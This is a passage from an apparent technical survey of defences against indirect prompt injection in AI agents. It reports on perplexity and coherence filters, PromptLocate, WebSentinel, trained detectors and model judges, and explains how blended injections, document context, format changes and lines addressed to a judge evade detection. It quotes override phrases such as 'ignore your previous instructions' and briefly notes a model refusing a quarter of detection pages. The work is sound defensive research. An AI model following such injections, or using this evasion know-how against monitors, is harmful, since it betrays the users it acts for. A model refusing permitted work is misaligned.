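High perplexity is also common in legitimate text. Shi and colleagues expect false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, and they doubt that one threshold or window size can suit every subject. This is a serious problem for agents, whose tools return a lot of this material. Suppose a legitimate delivery notice contains a 20-token tracking link whose random characters have an average loss of 6.0. The link's windowed perplexity is then about 403, the same as that of the gibberish in the earlier example.

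An operator could exempt links and code from the filter, but attackers could then put gibberish in them. Setting separate thresholds for emails, code and tables would reduce the false alarms without creating that gap, but it would require collecting clean samples of each. Neither measure helps detect a forged bill, because account numbers are hard to predict on genuine bills too.

### How well a foreign sentence can be spotted

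Coherence seems a more promising signal than perplexity, since a fluent sentence can still be out of place. Computational linguists have studied coherence separately from security. In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) replaced one sentence in a short document with a sentence from another document and tested whether models could find the substituted sentence.

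The researchers started from about 106,000 introductions to Wikipedia articles and 73,000 openings of CNN news stories, each three to eight sentences long. In slightly less than half of them, they replaced a sentence with one taken from the ten most similar documents in the same collection. They rejected candidates that were too close to the original sentence, because detecting those would require outside knowledge. Among the rest, they preferred sentences that an existing model had trouble detecting.

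Intruder sentences were almost impossible to recognise without the surrounding text. A model that saw Wikipedia sentences one at a time judged 55.4% of documents correctly, compared with 55.1% for always answering that there was no intruder. Given the whole document, the best model, ALBERT-xxLarge, did much better. The table gives its accuracy in deciding whether a document had an intruder and its F1 score for finding the intruder. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are intruders with the share of intruders that are flagged, and a perfect score is 100%.

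| Trained on | Tested on | Documents judged correctly | F1 for finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 81.7% | 71.5% |
| CNN | Wikipedia | 66.6% | 33.2% |
| CNN | CNN | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| Wikipedia | CNN | 89.1% | 86.7% |

A detector that always answered "no intruder" would be right for 57.3% of the Wikipedia documents and 50.6% of the CNN documents in these tests. On Wikipedia, the model trained on news was only nine points more accurate than that baseline, and its F1 score was less than half that of the model trained on Wikipedia. On an older, easier set of altered Wikipedia articles, where chance is 50%, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 53.1% when the training text came from technical chat logs instead. An agent may read an invoice, a forum thread and a log file within a minute, so it needs a coherence detector that works across different kinds of text.

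Crowd workers also found the task hard. They judged 66.6% of the Wikipedia documents correctly, with an F1 score of 35.9% for finding the intruder. Part of the reason is that many intruders didn't disrupt the text. When Shen and colleagues examined 100 altered documents, they found a break in the flow of information in only 58. In 27, the only problem was that the new sentence was false, which a reader can't detect without knowing the facts.

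ALBERT caught 181 altered documents that people had unanimously got wrong, and 97% of these required fact-checking. The model had been trained on Wikipedia before the experiment, and Shen and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts from that training as well as on coherence. This would inflate its results compared with what a detector could achieve on private email, because public text would not include details such as when a company's workshop begins or which account its supplier uses.

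Unaltered documents can also seem incoherent. For 11 of them, all five assigned crowd workers agreed that the document contained an intruder, because references or web addresses interrupted the flow.

The intruder sentences in this experiment came from documents on similar subjects but were not written to fit the host document. An attacker can read the host document and tailor a sentence to it. But an injection also has to cause some action, which may make it easier to detect than a random sentence from an encyclopedia. The experiment is therefore a guide to how hard it is to spot a foreign sentence in general, not an estimate of how often a detector would catch an injection.

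Other researchers try to detect changes of author. In PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions, systems have to find the points in a document where one writer takes over from another. Recent editions have included an easy version, in which the topic often changes with the author, and a hard version, in which the topic stays the same and systems have to rely on style.

Style has two drawbacks as a signal of injection. An attacker can imitate the host document's style, and may not need to if they write the whole document, as with a malicious email. Style can also change for harmless reasons, since email threads, shared notes and pages with comments normally have several authors. In the workshop notes, a colleague's legitimate addition would change the style just as a stranger's would.

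### PromptLocate: finding the injected part

Security researchers have built injection detectors that check for coherence. PromptLocate (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a document that another detector has flagged and tries, in three steps, to identify the injected part so that an operator can remove it and use the rest.

PromptLocate first splits the document into segments by comparing the embedding of each word with that of the next and cutting wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. It doesn't split by sentence because an injection can start in the middle of one. When the researchers placed injections at random points in the text, 72% of the segments that contained injected words contained nothing else, compared with 55% when they split the text by sentence.

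Next, PromptLocate searches for segments that contain injected instructions. It uses a modified version of DataSentinel, a detector trained on labelled attacks. DataSentinel tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the reply lacks the key, the model has presumably followed an instruction in the text instead.

A single segment often holds too little of an instruction to have this effect, so PromptLocate tests segments in groups. Suppose a document has eight segments and the fifth completes an injected command. The detector passes segments 1 to 4 together, flags 1 to 6, and then flags 1 to 5. PromptLocate concludes that segment 5 is contaminated, removes it, and repeats the search on the rest until the detector passes everything left. Testing groups compensates for the weakness of the modified DataSentinel, which missed 63% of contaminated segments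 when it examined them one at a time.

The last step deals with material that accompanies an injected instruction but isn't an instruction itself, such as a passage that the attacker wants the model to process. Here PromptLocate measures coherence. Let A be the user's task and the clean text so far, B a suspect stretch that follows an injected instruction, and C the text after B. The contextual inconsistency score is

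CIS = log P(C | A) − log P(C | A, B)

where P is the probability that a small language model, GPT-2 in the experiments, gives to the later text. If B belongs in the document, it should make C easier to predict, or at least no harder. If B is foreign, it should make C harder to predict, and the score is then positive. PromptLocate extends B one segment at a time until the score is positive and the detector passes the text that remains. If that never happens between two injected instructions, it treats everything between them as injected, which may delete honest text.

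Suppose the log probability of C is −40 without B. If B is an unrelated passage that lowers it to −46, the score is 6 and PromptLocate removes B. Now suppose B is the line in the workshop notes that gives the false start time of 11 a.m., and C is a note about lunch at 12:30. Because B is also about the schedule, it might raise the log probability of C to −38. The score would then be −2, and PromptLocate would treat the false time as part of the notes.

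PromptLocate performed very well against the attacks that Jia and colleagues used. They combined seven user tasks with seven injected tasks and ran seven kinds of attack, with 4,900 contaminated texts for each kind. They scored the overlap between the text that PromptLocate identified and the true injection, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every kind of attack. Without the inconsistency step, the average for one kind fell from 0.97 to 0.89, so the detector and the group search account for most of the score.

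PromptLocate also performed well on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for jobs such as banking and travel booking. Overlap ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Removing the text that PromptLocate identified cut the attack success rate from 65% to zero in the banking tasks and from 92% to 5% in tasks on the messaging service Slack.

False alarms are harder to assess, because PromptLocate runs only on documents a detector has flagged. In a test on product reviews, each product had seven honest reviews and three that together contained an injection. PromptLocate wrongly marked at most 1% of the honest reviews and missed at most 4% of the malicious ones. Because every set of reviews contained an attack, these rates don't measure how often the initial detector would flag an innocent set.

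Jia and colleagues also designed eight adaptive attacks against the individual steps. The two aimed at the inconsistency step were the most effective, but overlap was still 0.86 or higher. All eight used the same blatant style of injection, with its order to disregard earlier instructions. The experiments therefore tested whether an attacker could disrupt the search for a conspicuous command, but not whether the search would find an inconspicuous one.

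PromptLocate assumes that an injection serves a different task from the user's, which is why Jia and colleagues expect injected data to clash with the rest of the document. In seven of their 49 combinations of user task and injected task, both tasks are of the same type, such as sentiment classification, but the injection still brings its own instruction and its own text. A blended injection can omit both. In the workshop notes, for example, the attacker wants the announcement that the user requested, with one digit changed.

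The secret-key check behind DataSentinel relies on the injection giving the model a competing task. In its simpler, untrained form, the check flagged none of the malicious tool descriptions in the tool-selection study by Shi and colleagues, because the descriptions set no competing task and the model still returned the key. Liu and colleagues tested a related defence that checks whether the model's answer is a valid response to the user's request. It missed only 15 to 17% of attacks on classification tasks, because a summary, for example, is clearly not a "spam" or "not spam" label. It missed every attack on summarising and grammar correction, because nearly any text could pass as an answer. It also fails whenever the attacker wants a wrong answer of the right type, such as an announcement that gives the wrong time.

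### WebSentinel: judging each element against its page

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that an injection contain an instruction. It is designed for agents that browse the web, where an attack may be a fake form or a pop-up with no command to the model.

WebSentinel first extracts the parts of a page that attackers are known to use, which fall into eight types: forms, pop-ups, comments, emails, chat messages, issues on the software platform GitLab, duplicated page elements, and scripts that alter the page's pixels. Simple pattern matching finds most of them in the page's code. Pop-ups vary too much for this method, which found only 1% of them in one test, so WebSentinel uses a language model to look for them.

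A second language model then compares each part with the page around it. To keep the comparison manageable, WebSentinel removes menus, scripts and other material irrelevant to that part. For a comment, for example, it keeps the original post and the comment's reply chain, and drops the other discussions. The model checks whether the part duplicates something already on the page, pressures or misleads the reader, asks for sensitive data, or otherwise conflicts with the page's purpose. Another check guards against rejecting parts that do none of these things. If any part fails, WebSentinel flags the page and reports where the problem is.

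WebSentinel's results on one test attack are the clearest evidence that comparing text with its context can catch an attack that looks harmless alone. The attack adds a form or copies an existing field to collect the user's personal details. With the page as context, WebSentinel missed 1.2% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of comparable clean pages. Given each part in isolation, the same model missed 49.7% and wrongly flagged 54.8%. A request for an address is normal on a checkout page, so the detector needs the rest of the page to tell that there is already an address field.

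Across 3,698 attacked pages and 1,252 clean ones, WebSentinel classified 99.1% correctly, compared with 87.1% for the best existing method. It wrongly flagged about nine clean pages, or 0.7%. If one page in 1,000 carried an attack, roughly one in eight flagged pages would actually contain one, a far higher share than for most detectors at that attack rate.

On the same pages, Wang and colleagues scored how closely the text each method flagged matched the injected text, with 1 being a perfect match. PromptLocate averaged 0.17 and WebSentinel averaged 0.99. Much of PromptLocate's error came from DataSentinel, which flagged at least 95% of the clean pages in four of the five groups. A detector that works on short texts with a command appended may fail entirely on a long page full of buttons and forms.

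WebSentinel's own test was easier in some respects than real browsing. None of the clean pages had a duplicated element or a script that alters pixels, whereas all 712 pages from one attack had such a script. A rule that flagged every such script would have caught all 712 with no false alarms. Real websites use these scripts for charts, games and photo editing, and the test didn't measure how often WebSentinel would flag such sites.

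Wang and colleagues also ran one adaptive attack, using software that repeatedly rewrites an injection based on results. After up to 20 rounds, WebSentinel missed 2.0% of the attacks, up from 0.7%. It reduced the attack success rate from 64% to 6%. Wang and colleagues explain that an injection has to become less harmful to pass the checks. These results are encouraging, but a determined attacker could try many more than 20 rounds, and Wang and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

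WebSentinel assumes that an injected part is redundant, is coercive, requests excessive data or conflicts with the purpose of its page. Many attacks on browsing agents have one of these properties, but a product review that mentions real features and recommends the product has none of them, and neither does a polite comment that corrects a date. The extraction step also assumes that the injection is in one of the eight types of element. These don't include the main text of an article or a product description, so a line added there might never reach the second model.

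### SONAR: comparing a sentence with its own document

SONAR, a third detector, scores the relations between sentences, normalises the scores within each document and uses the result to decide what to prune. Normalising addresses the lack of a single threshold that suits every kind of text, a problem perplexity filters also have.

Suppose a sentence scores 0.20 in a document with a mean of 0.01. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would not flag it, even though its score is 20 times the document's average. In a loose collection of notes with a mean of 0.18, the same score would be ordinary. Comparing each sentence with its neighbours should therefore catch some injected instructions in tightly written documents without flagging every line of a document whose lines are loosely related, such as a shopping list.

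Comparing each sentence with the rest of the document works only if the injection is an outlier and most of the document is legitimate. A sentence that relates to its neighbours as closely as they relate to each other gets a normal score, however the detector scales it. When the attacker writes the entire document, as with the restructuring email that OpenAI described, there may be no legitimate text to use as a baseline. Jia and colleagues exclude that case from PromptLocate's scope, arguing that locating an injection is pointless if the attacker controls all the text.

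Some blended injections contradict the surrounding document. Once a stranger has added the 11 a.m. line to the workshop notes, it conflicts with the 10 a.m. line that is still there. A detector that compares sentences could flag the conflict. But a genuine correction from the organiser would create the same conflict, so the detector couldn't determine which line to remove.

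## Controlled tests of trained detectors and model judges

A trained detector learns to tell attacks from harmless text using labelled examples, whereas perplexity and coherence filters measure a property their designers chose. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that answers a question about the text. Either can screen tool outputs before the agent reads them. When one of them misses an injection, the cause may be the instruction's wording, the surrounding text, or a document format missing from the training data. Several experiments from 2026 vary these factors one at a time.

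### How a detector reaches a verdict

A trained detector is usually a small language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for "attack" and another for "harmless". The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. For example, outputs of 1 for attack and 3 for harmless give an attack probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. Many detectors can process only 512 tokens at a time, so operators often split longer documents into pieces and use the highest attack probability from any piece.

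A judge needs no training of its own. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu gave a model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score came from the probabilities that the model assigned to the first word of its answer:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.48, the score is 0.2. Some tests record only the yes-or-no answer, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

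A detector can rank texts well and still score most attacks below 0.5, the obvious threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives an extreme case. Jev is a judge that answers questions about an AI system's behaviour with a probability. In one test, on attacks from a game in which players try to make a model grant access without the access code, Jev's AUROC was 0.953, but its F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.095 because the median successful attack scored 0.40. Jev was given the model's reply without the attacker's message, and "access granted" is a failure only if the message lacked the code. Adding the message raised F1 to 0.716 but lowered AUROC by 0.038, because the attacker's text also influenced the judge.

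A more careful method, as with perplexity filters, is to set the detector's threshold so that it flags at most 1% of a sample of harmless texts. This works as long as the texts the detector later screens resemble the sample.

### The same instruction in different surroundings

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, varied an instruction's wording and its surroundings separately. The instructions came from BIPIA, a public collection of injections for emails, tables and other documents. Some had harmful content, such as a scam, while others sounded harmless but changed the form of the model's answer, such as by making it answer in another language or in emoji. Biswas scored each kind alone and inside a document, using ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2. The table gives the average attack probability.

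| Detector | Benign wording, alone | Benign wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector of indirect injections should score an instruction higher inside a document than alone. ProtectAI-v2 scored instructions lower inside a document, and its score for benign-worded ones fell by a factor of seven. Prompt Guard 2 assigned the benign-worded instructions a near-zero probability of being attacks in both settings.

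A document also makes the input longer, which could have lowered the scores by itself. To check, Biswas surrounded the same benign-worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent prose or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 in coherent prose and 0.600 in padding, so length can't explain the drop. Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero throughout.

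These instructions were not tailored to their documents. An order to answer in emoji is out of place in a business email, and a coherence detector would look for that mismatch. Even so, the ordinary prose around the order hid it from ProtectAI-v2. An attacker facing this detector therefore gets much of the benefit of camouflage without tailoring the instruction. Cutting the document into 512-token pieces wouldn't help much, because 600 characters of English fit into one piece along with the instruction.

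Biswas also tested whether a threshold chosen on one kind of text works on another. He set each detector's threshold to let through 99% of harmless stand-alone prompts, then applied it unchanged to documents. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of the benign-worded injections, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. They missed only 1 to 14% of jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its rules and resemble the detectors' training data.

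Choosing new thresholds made things worse. ProtectAI-v2 had wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless documents, so returning it to a 1% false-alarm rate required raising its threshold almost to the maximum, where it missed 99% of the injections. The two Prompt Guard 2 models missed 96% and 100% at their new thresholds. The three detectors' AUROCs on these documents ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, so no threshold could have separated the injections from the harmless text.

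Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, whether each input contained an injection. This judge seemed to do as badly as the trained detectors, but for a different reason. Its threshold, chosen on stand-alone prompts, was too strict for documents. At that threshold it missed 80.5% of the benign-worded injections in documents and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Its AUROC was 0.909, and lowering the threshold would have caught more attacks with a modest increase in false alarms.

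The judge follows instructions, so instructions in the text it examines can mislead it. When Biswas added a sentence addressed to the judge, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same sentence cut ProtectAI-v2's miss rate from 68% to 19% and that of the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 56% to 4%. The trained detectors apparently react to wording that sounds like an attack, which the added sentence supplied. That would also explain their false alarms on a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of that set.

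Few of the missed attacks were borderline. Their average attack probability was between about 0.001 and 0.007, so they looked safe to the operator. Sending only borderline cases to a slower check would therefore miss most of them.

These experiments used small detectors and documents from a single source, and the injected instructions always came at the end. The inputs were also short, with a median of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206, whereas an agent may open a page of several thousand. *LongPIBench* (2026) suggests that longer inputs are harder. When given longer pieces of text, most detectors missed more injections and raised fewer false alarms, and none balanced the two errors well at any length. The attacks included blatant commands to ignore earlier instructions, so longer context can weaken detection even when an injection does not blend in.

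### Emails that differ in one clause

Biswas put the same instruction in different settings, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian changed one clause within the same setting. Their 4,200 pairs include the two contracts emails described earlier, only one of which claims that the assistant already has permission to reply.

A language model wrote the pairs under rules meant to remove easy clues. Each email had to contain at least 80 words of realistic business correspondence, and the two versions had to match in tone and differ by at most 15 words in length. Both had to mention an assistant or an automated reply, so that those words alone couldn't identify the attack. The rules banned commands to ignore instructions and any mention of prompts or models. The false claims were of eight kinds, including invented policies, invented approval by a manager, and reports that other people's assistants had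 already replied.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on all 8,400 emails, counting those that claimed authority as attacks. The AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, respectively, so Prompt Guard scored a neutral email higher than one that claimed authority slightly more often than not.

A detector trained on these pairs would probably do much better, because phrases such as "pre-authorised" must be far more common in one version than in the other. The low scores show that the two products don't respond to claims of authority, but other software may still be able to find them. However, a detector that flagged such claims would also flag messages from honest colleagues who mention a real policy.

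The more basic problem is that neither detector received the user's request, which determines whether the assistant should reply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used two kinds of request. In one, the user wants only a summary, so the assistant shouldn't send anything, even if the email warmly invites a reply. In the other, the user wants the assistant to reply and confirm receipt, so it should reply to both versions. Because the disputed clause never changes the right action, a program could decide every case by comparing the proposed action with the request, without judging the clause.

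A detector that reads only the email can't be expected to give the right answer. Adding the user's request should help, most of all when the request is specific. "Summarise my legal emails" rules out sending one, but "pay my latest bill" fits a forged bill as well as a real one. The request also determines which instructions the agent needs. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant instruction in the same file as a hint the agent needed. The defences that kept agents from following the instruction often kept them from using the hint too.

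*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares a tool's output with the user's request. It uses a language model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. A small classifier takes the weights that link the words of the output to the words of the request and sorts the output into one of three classes: no instructions, instructions that serve the request, or instructions that conflict with it. Conflicting instructions tend to produce weaker attention to the request.

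In the main test, AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of the injections in tool outputs and had a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Prompt Guard 2 missed between 70% and 100%, depending on the subject. AlignSentinel did nearly as well on tool outputs from another group's benchmark. These results are strong evidence that the user's request helps detect attacks, but only attacks that depart from it. GPT-4o wrote the test material, and the injections were designed to pull the model away from the user's task. A line in the workshop notes giving 11 a.m. as the start time serves the request for an announcement, so even a perfect version of this detector would class it as helpful.

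Giving an existing detector the user's request can make it perform worse. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tests Sheltron, a small detector with an input slot for the user's goal. Filling the slot raised its AUROC on one benchmark from 0.86 to 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of attacks it caught fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, its false-alarm rate on another benchmark rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. AlignSentinel's developers trained it to compare text against the user's goal, but Sheltron's developers may not have, since its documentation doesn't describe this use of the slot.

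### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Agents mostly read records, lists and confirmations, which look quite different from the prompts and emails in many detector tests. For *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu obtained realistic tool outputs from AgentDojo, which supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks. Liu ran those calls without a model, which produced 339 outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the same environment, ran the calls again, and counted an output as injected if it had changed.

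A second set came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu planted instructions in its product names, which a marketplace seller could control. The third set was BIPIA. Liu tested fifteen detectors on all three sets, along with two judges that received the user's request. The table shows how many attacks some of the detectors caught when Liu set their thresholds to allow 1% false alarms on each set. The last two columns give false alarms on clean tool outputs at the default threshold.

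| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
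| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

PIGuard scored highest of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but caught almost nothing in AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on those two sets were unrelated. The two model judges are each more than twenty times the size of Horizon-Labs but caught fewer of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, between 54% and 78%.

PIGuard sometimes flagged clearly harmless text. It gave an attack score of 1.00 to an AgentDojo tool's reply that said only that a password had been updated. An agent that stopped at every flag would have failed 60% of AgentDojo's tasks with PIGuard and none with Horizon-Labs. Results on ordinary text are a poor guide to false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's outputs. False alarms were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, however, so operators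 can learn a lot about a detector's false alarms by running it on a few hundred clean outputs from their own tools.

Training data explains much of the difference between detectors. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu scored it only on BIPIA attacks absent from that data, but those attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections in documents and tool responses. Liu searched its public training sources for attack text from all three test sets and found none.

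Training on an attack's exact words did not help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar format. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the tool outputs carrying an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying a new one.

Shire and Kim found a similar gap in false alarms. A detector blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts from elsewhere, despite an F1 score above 0.98 on texts like its training data. The researchers had chosen texts on security-related subjects to provoke mistakes, so a third isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

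BIPIA also sorts its attacks by purpose. Almost every detector did worst on attacks that asked for a harmless job unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, caught 93% of these. The next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

Unrelated requests got through most often even though they fit the task worst, the opposite of what one would expect if detectors worked by noticing what doesn't belong. This is consistent with Biswas's finding that an order to answer in emoji can go undetected inside a business email. These detectors seem to recognise the forms of attack in their training data, so an injection that blends in may be no harder for them to catch than an equally unfamiliar one that is plainly off topic. The judges' results are harder to interpret. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of attacks that altered the form of the answer, but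 Liu asked it about unrequested actions and tasks, and it might have caught more if asked a different question.

All the attacks were fixed strings from public benchmarks. The AgentDojo attacks openly address the model, with phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions". Horizon-Labs's 82% result therefore shows that a small detector can find conspicuous commands inside tool outputs while leaving harmless outputs alone, but not how well it would detect the restructuring email.

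### Pairing each attacked page with a clean copy

A detector can also score well without learning to recognise injections. If the attacked pages in its training set are mostly forum threads and the harmless ones mostly news articles, it can learn to recognise forums instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, removed this shortcut by pairing every attacked page with an otherwise identical page that lacks the injection. The collection has 38,675 such pairs, most built around injections from live websites. It covers twelve kinds of site, from news articles and shared documents to email and checkout pages.

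Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs to train a detector called BrowseSafe-Guard and kept 9,175 for testing. The text version has 0.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of current models. It gives each page a score f, where a higher value means that an attack is more likely. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean twin x⁻, training minimises this loss:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · ln(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

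Binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual penalty for a wrong classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label. The last term compares the twins and shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above the clean page's. The target margin m is 0.5, and the comparison's weight λ is 0.75.

Suppose a page asks visitors to log in and also carries an injection. A detector that reacts mainly to the login request gives the twins similar scores, such as 2.0 and 1.5. A detector that reacts to the injection might give them 2.0 and −2.0. The formula yields these penalties:

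| What the detector reacts to | Attacked page | Clean twin | Classification penalty | Weighted pairwise penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The login request | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 1.43 |
| The injection | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Only the injection can widen the gap between the two pages' scores, because the login request is on both pages and reacting to it raises both scores. The training directly addresses the problem that legitimate documents are full of instructions, since each clean version keeps its buttons, help text and requests, and the detector has to learn not to flag them.

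A deployed detector has no matched version of the page to compare with. BrowseSafe-Guard scores overlapping 512-token windows and takes the highest score as the page's score, so one suspicious passage is enough to flag a long page.

Chen and colleagues compared it with sixteen other models, including several of the strongest available in autumn 2026. They gave the general-purpose models a written detection policy and asked for a verdict on each page. Browsing agents receive pages in different forms, so the test used three: the original HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links), and the accessibility tree (an outline that browsers produce for screen readers). Each cell gives the F1 score, followed by the share of clean pages wrongly flagged.

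| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (0.8B) | 98.3 / 1.4% | 93.3 / 7.4% | 93.0 / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 / 14.3% | 91.3 / 15.1% | 91.6 / 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, pages it answered | 90.4 / 6.5% | 88.6 / 8.5% | 88.5 / 8.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 86.6 / 23.6% | 87.2 / 20.4% | 85.9 / 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 / 4.0% | 84.9 / 3.8% | 84.4 / 4.8% |

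Claude Fable 5.1 has two rows because it refused to judge 25–30% of the pages. It refused 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones, so a refusal is some evidence of an attack, but blocking every refused page would also block many clean ones.

The small detector's lead comes mainly from raising fewer false alarms. Half the test pages carried an injection, so the true-positive rate can be calculated from the F1 score and the false-positive rate. On HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 98% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra 96.5%, but Astra wrongly flagged ten times as many clean pages. On Markdown, Astra caught about 97% of the attacks and BrowseSafe-Guard 94%, but Astra's false-positive rate was twice as high. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely flagged a clean page but missed roughly a fifth of the attacks on HTML.

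BrowseSafe-Guard's threshold can also be adjusted. At a stricter setting, its false-positive rate was 0.8% on HTML, 0.9% on Markdown and 1.2% on the accessibility tree, and it still caught about 97% of the attacks on HTML and 83.5% on the other two formats. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, about one in ten of its HTML flags would be correct at that setting, compared with one in 150 for Astra. Screening 1,000 pages costs about $0.18 in computing time, while the leading commercial models cost between $19 and $181. An agent's operator could afford to run it on every page and send the flagged ones to a larger model.

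This is the best evidence so far that detection can work. The pages are long and varied, the clean ones contain legitimate instructions, and a detector can't succeed by recognising the type of page. But the comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because its training and test pages came from the same collection, whereas the commercial models had only the written policy. Liu's results suggest that this is a large advantage and that BrowseSafe-Guard might do worse on calendars or bank records. Training on matching data is still practical for an operator that can collect examples from its own traffic.

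The page's format also affects which attacks a detector finds. Although Chen and colleagues checked that every injection remained complete in every format, switching from HTML to Markdown cut detection by 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of attack: attempts to override the agent's preferences, lures about which tools are available, and attempts to give the agent a new role. Detection of explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions fell by only 4 points. HTML can show that a sentence sits in a hidden element or a form field, and Markdown loses much of that information. A detector can still recognise a blatant command from its wording, but it probably relies more on the lost clues to find the other types.

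Checking several forms of the same page catches some attacks that a single form misses. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks using the best single form and 88% when a flag on any of the three forms counted. Counting any flag would also produce more false alarms on clean pages, because each extra check is another chance for a mistake. For agents that work from screenshots, a second version of BrowseSafe-Guard reached an F1 score of 93.3 with 6.1% false alarms, while the best of four general-purpose models reached 78.7 with 28.1%.

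None of the detectors received the user's task, although each pair includes one. A detector trained on the task as well could learn the comparison AlignSentinel makes, on far more realistic pages.

The main limit is that few of the injections blend in. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection isn't in the same language as the page. The collection also includes a page only if language models detected an injection in it in at least four of six votes, so it excludes attacks those models couldn't recognise. Chen and colleagues labelled the wording of 37,095 injections as explicit, 1,182 as indirect and 398 as stealthy. Missing every stealthy injection would lower a detector's overall detection rate by about one percentage point.

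## Experiments on whether agents follow injections that fit the document

An injection that a detector misses does harm only if the agent acts on it. By autumn 2026, most leading models refused nearly every injected request that was clearly unrelated to the user's task. They did much worse when the attacker asked for the user's own task with one detail changed, or could keep revising a failed attempt.

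### Goals close to the right answer

The workshop notes with the false 11 a.m. start come from NTBench, the benchmark that Gong and colleagues built to test such attacks. They started each attack from a correct outcome. For language tasks, such as answering a question from a document, they used a model's output on the task without an injection. For agent tasks, they took the correct next step from an existing benchmark's solution. A language model then proposed outcomes that kept most of the correct one but added an error or something harmful, and wrote an instruction to produce each.

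In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify. The correct tool call schedules payments of 50.00 starting April 1. An "incorrect" attack changes the start date to April 2, and a "harmful" one raises the amount to 51.00. For comparison, Gong and colleagues also ran attacks with fixed goals from existing benchmarks, such as changing the user's password.

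A different answer can still be correct, so a language model or a set of rules screened the proposed outcomes. Three experts then reviewed 600 of those that passed and judged, by majority vote, that 87 to 98% were incorrect or harmful as intended, depending on the group.

Gong and colleagues also measured how far each goal in the language tasks was from what a model would do anyway. They compared the average log probabilities that a model, given the clean task, assigned to the attacker's outcome and to the correct one. The median gap was 53 to 74% smaller for incorrect outcomes than for fixed goals, and 45 to 61% smaller for harmful outcomes, so injections with these goals have to change the model's behavior less.

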